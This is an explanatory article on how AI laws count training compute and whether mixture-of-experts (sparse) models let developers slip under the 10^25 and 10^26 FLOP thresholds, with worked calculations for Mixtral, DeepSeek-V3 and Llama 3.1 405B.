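# Is Sparsity a Loophole in Compute-Based AI Regulation?

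## What do compute thresholds count, and what makes a model sparse?

A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic, set by lawmakers, above which a developer training an AI model takes on legal duties. These include duties such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing safety documents or reporting serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws that use compute thresholds. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

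Some models, called sparse, need far fewer operations than their size suggests. The best-known sparse design is the mixture of experts, which leaves most of the model unused on any given piece of text. A dense model uses all of its parts on every piece of text. Some critics of the thresholds conclude that a developer could choose a sparse design to stay under the legal limit.

### What a FLOP is

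A floating-point number is stored as a few significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point, as in scientific notation. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two such numbers. Almost all of a language model's computation consists of these two operations. The model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, the prediction is compared with the actual token, and the parameters are adjusted slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of operations in this whole process. It is often confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

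In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs at the two best-known legal thresholds. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, each running at 40% of a peak speed of about 2,000 trillion operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) would then take about 35 million chip-hours, or about 145 days on 10,000 chips, and cost roughly $69 million. Clark added half as much again for bugs and failed attempts, which brought the total to about $104 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth of that, a little over $10 million. These estimates use 2024 prices and cover only the chips, not salaries or data.

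### Why laws count operations

Testing is the best way for a regulator to find out how dangerous a model is, but it requires a finished model and people who know how to run the tests. Developers also need to know whether a law covers them before anyone has run a test. They can estimate training compute before the run begins, because they have to reserve chips and settle the model's size and the amount of data in advance.

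California's legislature wrote this preference into its statute. The act, which AGORA's public database of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The act also covers a developer who has only started a training run, if the developer "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the compute threshold.

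Outsiders can often make a fair estimate of a model's training compute. The European Commission is the EU's executive body and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example. The developer of one language model had disclosed in the model's fact sheet that training took 370,000 hours of H100 chip time. The Commission multiplied those hours by the chip's peak speed, assumed that the chips ran at half of it, and got about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed 50%, and the method fails when a developer discloses nothing about its hardware. Even so, compute is easier to estimate from outside than a model's skill at, say, designing a pathogen, which nobody can work out from a line in a fact sheet.

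Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in a paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites for its arithmetic, found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its training compute grows. Since then, larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and the Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It still chose compute as the most suitable approach for now, partly because compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

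### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines under the AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Sign that the model is "general-purpose": technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content | As above, but the line itself is not binding |
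| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | A transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much the same as California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Much the same as New York. Above $500 million in revenue, also a yearly outside audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 |

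The two European thresholds differ in legal weight. The 10^25 threshold is written into the Act itself, and the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change it. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers peculiar to the most advanced models. The count is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning and some of the compute used to produce training data as well as the main run. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm note published by Legal 500, says that providers of general-purpose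 models have had duties since 2 August 2025 and that the Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026.

The 10^23 FLOP line appears only in the guidelines. A recital in the Act's preamble describes general-purpose models by their size, as having "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data. To convert that description into a number of operations, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission chose the round figure in that range, 10^23, as the criterion. There are exceptions: a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the line can be general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

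The three American definitions deliberately match almost word for word. New York amended its act in March 2026 to align it with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as modelled in large part on the other two. All three define a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Like California's, the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also count the operations used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the developer applies to an earlier model.

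Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model, stating the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as in California and Illinois, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a federal reporting duty at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

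Every threshold in the table is a number of operations, not parameters, even where lawmakers started from a parameter count, as they did for the European 10^23. A model's size therefore matters to these laws only through the number of operations its training takes.

### Six operations per parameter per token

For a dense model there is a simple rule that connects size with arithmetic, and the Commission's guidelines include it:

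C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens that pass through the model in training. If the developer trains on the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

The 6 is the number of operations performed per parameter for each token. Most of a language model consists of grids of parameters, and a layer multiplies a list of incoming numbers by such a grid. For each parameter, the chip multiplies it by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. These happen in the forward pass, which produces a prediction.

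Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. At every grid, this takes two more multiplications of the same size as the original. One gives the correction for the grid's parameters, and the other gives the error signal that the layer before needs for its own backward calculation. Each multiplication takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes four. Adding the two from the forward pass gives six operations per parameter.

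For example, a matrix that turns three numbers into two has six parameters. For each token, the forward pass takes 12 operations (six multiplications and six additions) and the backward pass takes 24. The total is 36 operations, or six per parameter.

The rule omits some operations. A language model also compares tokens with one another, and the number of operations this takes grows with the length of the text, not with the number of parameters. The Commission treats these operations as negligible in large models. The step that updates the parameters happens once per batch of tokens, so it accounts for a tiny share of the total.

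A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough data, as with two of the Commission's eight models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds the Commission's threshold.

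By the same rule, a dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 at about 111 billion parameters and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion, not counting any fine-tuning. Training on twice the data would halve both parameter counts.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

All of this rests on the assumption that every parameter takes part in the processing of every token. A mixture-of-experts model breaks it.

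The standard language model, called a transformer, is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention block lets each token draw information from other tokens in the text. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, each layer has one feed-forward network, and all tokens go through it. A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention block but replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, and adds a small component called the router (or gating function) in front of them.

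Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token. Each token reaches the experts as a list of a few thousand numbers. The router multiplies that list by a small grid of its own parameters to produce a score for each expert. Only the two experts with the highest scores process the token, each with its own parameters. The layer then adds their outputs, giving more weight to the expert with the higher score, and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router and eight experts. The next token may well go to a different pair.

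The routers and experts are trained together, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Different tokens take different routes, so every expert gets trained over the course of the run. The backward pass for a token follows the same route as the forward pass, so an expert that the token skipped adds no operations in either pass.

Such a model therefore has two sizes. Total parameters are all the parameters that the model stores. Active parameters are those that process any one token. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, a survey of language models, give 47 billion total and about 13 billion active for Mixtral. The two figures are enough to take the model apart. Call the part that every token uses, mostly the attention blocks, S, and call one expert, added up over all the layers, E. Then:

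- S + 8E = 47 billion (everything stored)
- S + 2E = 13 billion (what one token uses)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives 6E = 34 billion, so one expert has about 5.7 billion parameters and the shared part about 1.7 billion. Together they have roughly 7 billion, hence the "7B" in the name. The total is 47 billion rather than eight times seven because the model stores the shared part only once. Every token uses the shared part, so 28% of the parameters are active, slightly more than the 25% of experts that each token is routed to.

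Newer designs are much sparser. According to the same survey, DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, or about 5.5%, per token.

In the debate about thresholds, sparsity means routing each token to a few experts. The word has other, unrelated meanings in the same field, and they get mixed up. Some engineers use it for deleting parameters from a trained model to make it smaller. Chip makers list speeds "with sparsity" on their data sheets, which refers to a hardware shortcut for skipping zeros. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second with sparsity for the H100, and Clark halved that figure in his calculation because the shortcut generally does not help in training.

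The Commission offers its formula, in which P is the total number of parameters, only for "some dense large language models". The formula doesn't suit a sparse model like Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them to process any given token. Setting P to 47 billion gives an answer about 3.6 times as high as setting it to 13 billion.

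## What is the argument that sparsity is a loophole?

A sparse model such as Mixtral takes about as much arithmetic to train as a dense model the size of its active part. If it performs better than that dense model, its training compute makes it look weaker than it is. Critics of compute thresholds have built on this observation, though few of them spell out every step. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

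1. The laws select models for closer scrutiny by the number of operations used to train them.
2. A sparse model reaches a given level of capability with fewer operations than a dense model.
3. The developer chooses the architecture, and makes that choice before training, knowing where the threshold lies.
4. The saving is large enough to bring some models from above the threshold to below it.
5. So a developer can design a model that is as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind and still stay under the threshold.

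Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 3. Premises 2 and 4 are empirical, and some algebra shows what premise 4 requires. Let T be the threshold and C the training compute of a dense model. Let k be the compute saving factor, which is the training compute of a dense model divided by that of a sparse model that performs equally well. The sparse model then needs C/k operations. It escapes a threshold that would have caught the dense model only if

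T < C ≤ k × T

With an illustrative k of 3, the European window would run from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP as a dense design would still exceed the EU threshold as a sparse one. Sparsity can therefore bring a model under the threshold only if its dense version would have exceeded it by less than a factor of k.

A developer can also use the saving to train a more capable model. Suppose its budget is 9 × 10^24 operations, so it was never going to cross the European threshold. With k at 3, a sparse design would give it a model as good as a dense one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 operations. The developer hasn't evaded the threshold, but its model is more capable than you would expect from its compute.

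The argument also assumes that capability is the right thing for a threshold to track. The AI Act's presumption of "high impact capabilities" rests on the same assumption. Wachter (2024) rejects it in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, pointing out that bias, misinformation and false answers occur in small models too. Wachter cites racist and sexist output from a below-threshold model made by the German company Aleph Alpha. If these are the harms that matter most, a threshold that measured capability perfectly would still miss many of them.

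People who call sparsity a loophole may mean any of three things: that the rules don't specify how to count a sparse model's operations (a counting gap), that the count is correct but understates what the model can do (a proxy gap), or that developers choose sparse designs to stay under the threshold (deliberate avoidance). Each can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### The counting gap

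Suppose a developer trains a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 4 × 10^25 FLOP counting total parameters, or 2.2 × 10^24 counting only active ones. The EU threshold lies between the two. If the rules left open which parameters to count, the developer could avoid the threshold by picking the smaller figure, without changing the model.

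The main point about mixture-of-experts models in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is that policy frameworks did not specify how to treat them, even though some of the best-performing systems in use were models of this kind. Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, asked whether the count should include the compute for every expert or only for the experts that are active when the model runs. She recommended including all of it, because the model's final performance depends on all the experts.

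That recommendation has two possible readings, and Hooker does not say which she means. It could mean counting every operation the chips performed in training. This count includes all the experts, since each trains on some of the tokens, and the result is close to the figure for active parameters. Or it could mean counting as if every expert had processed every token, which gives the much larger figure for total parameters and includes operations the chips never performed. The option she rejects is hard to apply to a model like Mixtral. The active experts change from token to token, so there is no fixed group whose training compute anyone could count separately.

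In a mixture of experts, the experts and the router train together, as Hooker's essay explains. She contrasts them with ensembles, which are separate models that developers combine only after training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on her essay, instead describes a mixture of experts as a combination of "independently trained" models, and warns that adding up the compute of all of them could give a figure out of proportion to the risk. That warning applies to ensembles rather than to mixtures of experts.

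*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by Harned published by the law firm Fenwick, can cause similar confusion. Harned does not discuss sparse models, so his note is not evidence about them either way. He warns that new architectures may cause trouble for the thresholds, and his main example, "Mixture of Agents", is not a mixture of experts despite its name. Researchers linked six complete, openly available language models so that each could see the others' answers, and the combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of answer quality. Harned finds it unclear how the thresholds would apply to such a system. His other example is a transformer that avoids matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a normal model's arithmetic. Its developers had scaled it only to about 3 billion parameters.

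The counting gap is the easiest of the three claims to check, because it is mostly a question about legal texts. We can check it by looking at what the statutes and official guidance say about idle parameters, and whether developers who follow them get the same number for the same training run. Verifying that number is a separate problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that regulators rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical means of checking them.

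### The proxy gap

Even with clear rules for counting training compute, it would remain an imperfect proxy for capability. A sparse model could still be more capable than a dense model with the same training compute, just as a model trained on better data could be.

This argument is the core of Hooker's critique, but sparsity is only a small part of her case. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better data, fine-tuning, access to tools and longer inputs can all improve a model with little or no extra training compute. New architectures can also change how much performance a given amount of compute yields, and her examples are the transformer and the convolutional networks that transformed image recognition. She says that mixtures of experts often bring "powerful efficiency gains", but she does not argue that developers could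 use those gains to get under a threshold.

Her most striking figures come from a public leaderboard for open models. In about two years, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from roughly 39% to 77%. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because the comparison limits parameters but not operations. Some of the improvement may have come from training small models on more text, as with the Commission's 600-million-parameter example, and a threshold would count that extra training. The Cohere primer cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the far larger Falcon 180B. Both models are dense, so sparsity doesn't explain the result.

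*Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026), by two lawyers at the firm Cravath, is the clearest recent statement of the argument that names mixture-of-experts models. It lists them first among several designs that reduce the computation needed for training. Another is Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that the lawyers say performed similarly to transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They think it highly likely that such models will come to rival the current leaders and make the thresholds obsolete. For mixtures of experts, though, they report only that several labs "claim" significantly lower compute costs, without giving a figure. The article supports premise 2 in general terms but does not settle premise 4.

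Other critics rely on sparse models without saying so. The main example in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) is R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Van der Geest, who works for the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, credits R1's "innovative architectural design" with allowing it to perform comparably to much larger models with far less compute. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model built on DeepSeek-V3, so sparsity is probably part of the explanation. But DeepSeek also saved compute in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how much each method contributed.

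Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter post, makes almost the opposite point, that general progress lets small models catch up with a large sparse one. It describes GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with 1.8 trillion parameters, and observes that models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks 18 months later.

To show that sparsity causes a proxy gap, researchers would have to train sparse and dense models on the same data and compare how many operations each needs to reach the same performance. It would also help to find sparse models below a threshold that match dense models above it on tests of dangerous abilities. Even then, if differences in data quality change capability per operation more than sparsity does, sparsity is a minor part of compute's general weakness as a proxy, and singling it out as a loophole would be misleading.

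The recent complaint in Brussels is that the threshold catches too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an April 2026 comment for the news service MLex, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Both complaints can be right, because an outdated threshold can catch many unremarkable models and still miss a few strong ones.

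### Deliberate avoidance

The most serious charge is that developers would choose a design to escape the law. Wachter gives the best-known account of this incentive, writing that the threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them less dangerous. She doesn't mention sparsity. She discusses distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, and asks whether the law should go by the large model's compute.

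Harned describes how a company might exploit this by training a large model with more than 10^25 operations, never releasing it in the EU, and selling only the smaller model trained from it. He doubts this would work, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by its capabilities, whatever its compute. The same objection applies to a developer who relies on sparsity, at least in Europe.

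Cohere's primer also predicts that developers will limit training compute and improve their models by other means, and van der Geest predicts much the same. The most specific example of gaming in Hooker's essay concerns President Biden's executive order, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker pointed out that a developer could avoid that threshold by keeping such data below half of the total.

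Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn come closest to the complete sparsity argument. They name mixtures of experts as a way to save compute, and later warn that thresholds may steer developers towards designs that need fewer operations. They also imagine developers who stop training at the threshold and release more error-prone models as a result. In that case the threshold would at least have limited the model's capability. If premise 2 holds, a developer who switches to a sparse design gives up no capability, so sparsity would be the more worrying way to avoid the threshold.

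The most systematic treatment of the subject, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), omits sparsity. It examines techniques that reduce training compute while preserving or improving capability, which a sparse design would seem to do. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss fine-tuning, reusing an earlier model, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute when the model runs. They also mention scaffolding, compression and solution choice as deserving study. They call the four techniques they discuss illustrative, so the omission doesn't mean they judged sparsity not to be a loophole. One possible reason for it is that all four let a model benefit from operations that a regulator's count might leave out, such as those used to train an earlier model. A sparse model has no such uncounted operations, because its idle experts perform none. Ansari's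 short list of ways round the thresholds (distillation, fine-tuning and training spread across reporting boundaries) also omits sparsity.

None of these critics identifies a developer who has chosen a sparse design to stay under a threshold. Their claims are about incentives, and the incentive to avoid regulation is hard to separate from the incentive to save money. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute is a cost for developers even without regulation. At the 2024 prices in Jack Clark's estimate, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations costs roughly $20 million to $30 million. A design that needs a third as many operations would save two-thirds of that, whether or not a law sets a threshold at 10^25. Any cost-conscious company would adopt such a design, so choosing one is very weak evidence that a developer meant to avoid regulation.

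Better evidence would be internal documents or testimony that mention the threshold as a reason for the design. Without those, researchers could look at how much compute training runs use. If thresholds influence designs, unusually many models should fall just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations and unusually few just above, and this pattern should appear only after lawmakers announced those numbers. Such a cluster would still not show that developers used sparsity to stay below the threshold, because they could also have trained on less data. The test also depends on compute figures that come mostly from developers, and a developer trying to avoid the threshold would have a reason to report a low figure.

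## How is the training compute of a sparse model counted?

Whether the law leaves a counting gap depends mostly on the annex to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which explains how developers should estimate training compute. The annex has no rule for sparse models, but its general approach is to count the operations that the chips perform. The chips perform none for an idle expert, so the natural figure for a sparse model is based on active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting total parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

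### What goes into the count

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts cumulative training compute, which generally means all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

A developer that uses a model to write private training data has to count the compute for writing it, including any text it later discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. It can leave out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may look like any other public text. It can also leave out evaluations, failed experiments and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, the compute used to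 train the larger model doesn't count either, which for now answers the question Wachter raised.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would go further and leave out the compute used to generate any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they note that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The study is one of six that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

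A developer may use any method to count training compute, as long as it judges the result to be accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must also document its assumptions. With that margin, the true figure behind a reported 7 × 10^24 FLOP could be as high as 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, while the true figure behind a reported 8 × 10^24 could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

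All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second but makes the numbers coarser. Erben and colleagues point out that two models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in capability when one uses 16 bits and the other 32, so counting lower-precision operations for less would make the count a worse guide to capability.

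Their study departs from this principle in one place. For an experimental kind of network that stores each parameter in about one bit, they suggest counting 0.16 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six. They got that number by comparing the energy used by the two kinds of arithmetic, not by counting operations. The Commission's equal-counting rule gives no basis for such a discount.

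### The two methods

The European Commission describes two ways to make the estimate, and developers can choose between them. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The Commission used this method, with 370,000 chip-hours, for its estimate from a fact sheet.

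The architecture-based method starts from the model:

C = number of full passes × operations per full pass

A full pass is one forward pass and one backward pass. This formula works for any neural network trained in the usual way, dense or sparse, if the developer knows how many operations a pass takes.

The shortcut C ≈ 6 × P × D is a special case of this formula. The Commission's version defines P as total parameters, so it suits only dense models. The annex has no equivalent shortcut for sparse models and never mentions mixtures of experts or active parameters. Its worked examples that use the shortcut treat every parameter as active.

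The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) when technology or practical experience makes it necessary, and it can amend or withdraw them. It doesn't seem to have changed them yet. In May 2026 their download page still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, mentions guidelines on the same subject published on 18 July 2026. This is weak evidence of a revision, because the day and month are identical and the year may well be a misprint for 2025.

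### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters, the two possible counts are:

- active: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- total: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is 18 times the first.

For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Erben and colleagues. By the same formula, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, nearly the same amount of text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Llama needed more than 11 times as much compute because each token passed through 405 billion parameters, compared with 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3. Llama's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3's is well below it, even though DeepSeek-V3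 stores two-thirds more parameters.

If P meant total parameters for every model, DeepSeek-V3 would appear to have used about 60% more compute than Llama, rather than less. Neither model reaches the American threshold of 10^26 on any of these counts, so for these models the choice of P matters only in Europe.

These figures cover pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, but the European count is cumulative and includes later training. For R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that later training took about 20% of the compute budget. If the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training was the other 80%, the total is about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the threshold.

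Generating private synthetic data could add more compute, but only forward passes are needed, which take two operations per active parameter per token. To get from 3.3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, a developer using a model with 37 billion active parameters would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times as many as V3 was trained on.

### Checking the count against the chip hours

DeepSeek also reported that the training run took about 2.8 million GPU hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which works out to about 57 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has slower links to other chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic.

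The hardware-based method requires a peak speed and a utilisation rate, and DeepSeek's figure for GPU hours includes neither. The Commission asks for the chip's "peak theoretical performance" but doesn't specify the number format. Its worked example for the H100 uses 989 trillion operations per second, the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is 1,979 trillion. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the training format, and they report that language model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of it. The table shows the training compute for 2.8 million GPU hours under different assumptions.

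| Utilisation | At the 16-bit peak | At the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

Under the assumptions in the Commission's H100 example (the 16-bit peak and 50% utilisation), DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about half the European threshold. Using the 8-bit peak instead doubles the figure to 9.97 × 10^24, less than half a percent below the threshold, and also assuming 51% utilisation would put it above. The same training run on the same chips can therefore fall above or below the threshold, depending on two assumptions that the guidelines leave to the developer.

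This mostly shows that 50% is a bad guess for utilisation here, rather than a serious problem with the counting rules. The count from active parameters, 3.3 × 10^24, corresponds to a utilisation of about 33% at the 16-bit peak or 16% to 17% at the 8-bit peak. The 33% is normal, and the lower figure is somewhat below the usual range, perhaps because some of the work was still in 16 bits and because chips training a sparse model spend time sending tokens to experts on other chips. A developer that knows how many tokens it trained on and how many parameters each token used has no reason to assume a utilisation.

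The 30% rule supports the same conclusion. If 3.3 × 10^24 is accurate to within 30%, the true figure is between 2.3 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24. If 9.97 × 10^24 is accurate to within 30%, the true figure is between about 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. These ranges don't overlap, so a developer can't honestly believe that both figures are accurate to within 30%.

The total-parameter count fails this check. It gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations, but the chips could have performed at most 2.0 × 10^25 in 2.8 million chip-hours, even running at full 8-bit speed without a pause. The count is three times that maximum, so it can't be the number of operations actually performed.

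Another easy mistake with the hardware-based method is to use the "with sparsity" speed from Nvidia's data sheet, which is unrelated to mixture-of-experts sparsity. At 50% utilisation, that speed would give an estimate of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, twice the threshold.

A hardware-based estimate of training compute depends on how utilisation is defined. Erben and colleagues define it as the number of tokens a system processes per second, divided by the most it could process given the chips and the model's architecture. Calculating that maximum requires knowing how many operations one token takes, which is what the architecture-based method calculates. A hardware estimate that uses this definition will automatically agree with the architecture-based estimate, so their agreement is little evidence that either is correct. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if the utilisation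 comes from somewhere else, such as the chips' own counters or the typical range for similar systems.

The choice of peak speed also affects estimates unrelated to DeepSeek. Jack Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations takes 35 million chip-hours, using the H100's 8-bit peak and 40% utilisation. With the Commission's 16-bit peak and 50% utilisation, the same run takes about 56 million chip-hours.

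### Why active parameters are the right count

A count of only the active parameters still includes the compute used to train every expert. This answers the strongest objection to the method, which is Hooker's correct point that a model's performance depends on all its experts.

Mixtral shows why. Each token goes to two of its eight experts, so if the router spreads the work evenly, each expert processes a quarter of the tokens. One expert has about 5.7 billion parameters. For a training run of D tokens, the operations for all eight come to

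8 × 6 × 5.7 billion × D/4 = 6 × 11.4 billion × D

and 11.4 billion is the size of two experts, which is the expert part of the 13 billion active parameters. We get the same answer whether we add up the experts one by one or follow a single token and multiply. The work needn't be even, either. If one expert gets half the tokens and another almost none, the total stays the same, because each token still goes to two experts.

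The statutes fit this reading too, since their thresholds are numbers of operations and not of parameters.

Erben and colleagues write that developers "should only count operations involving active parameters", which for a mixture of experts means the experts that the router activates. They replace the Commission's P with the number of parameters active in each forward pass. They think the hardware-based method needs no special rule, since chips that do less work for each token finish sooner.

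Their annex builds on earlier guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They describe that guidance as a consensus among several leading AI developers, but they don't attribute the rule for sparse models to the Forum. One of the four, Jaime Sevilla, co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models' training compute.

A reader could still misapply their annex, because it uses the word "active" in two senses. For models in which the developer freezes some parameters and trains only the others, it gives the formula (2 × active + 4 × total) × D, where "active" means the parameters still being trained. The formula is correct for frozen parameters, which still take four operations each per token instead of six. But anyone who put in DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters would get 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the European threshold.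 That figure is too high because V3's idle experts are not frozen. An expert that is idle for one token takes no operations for that token and is trained on others.

Erben and colleagues also want developers to report the results of both methods and to use an average for the legal threshold. They compared the methods on 23 models from Epoch's database and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, the factor is 1.5 under the Commission's assumptions, which is not unusual. At the 8-bit peak with 50% utilisation, the factor is 3, which would be a reason to look more closely at the assumptions.

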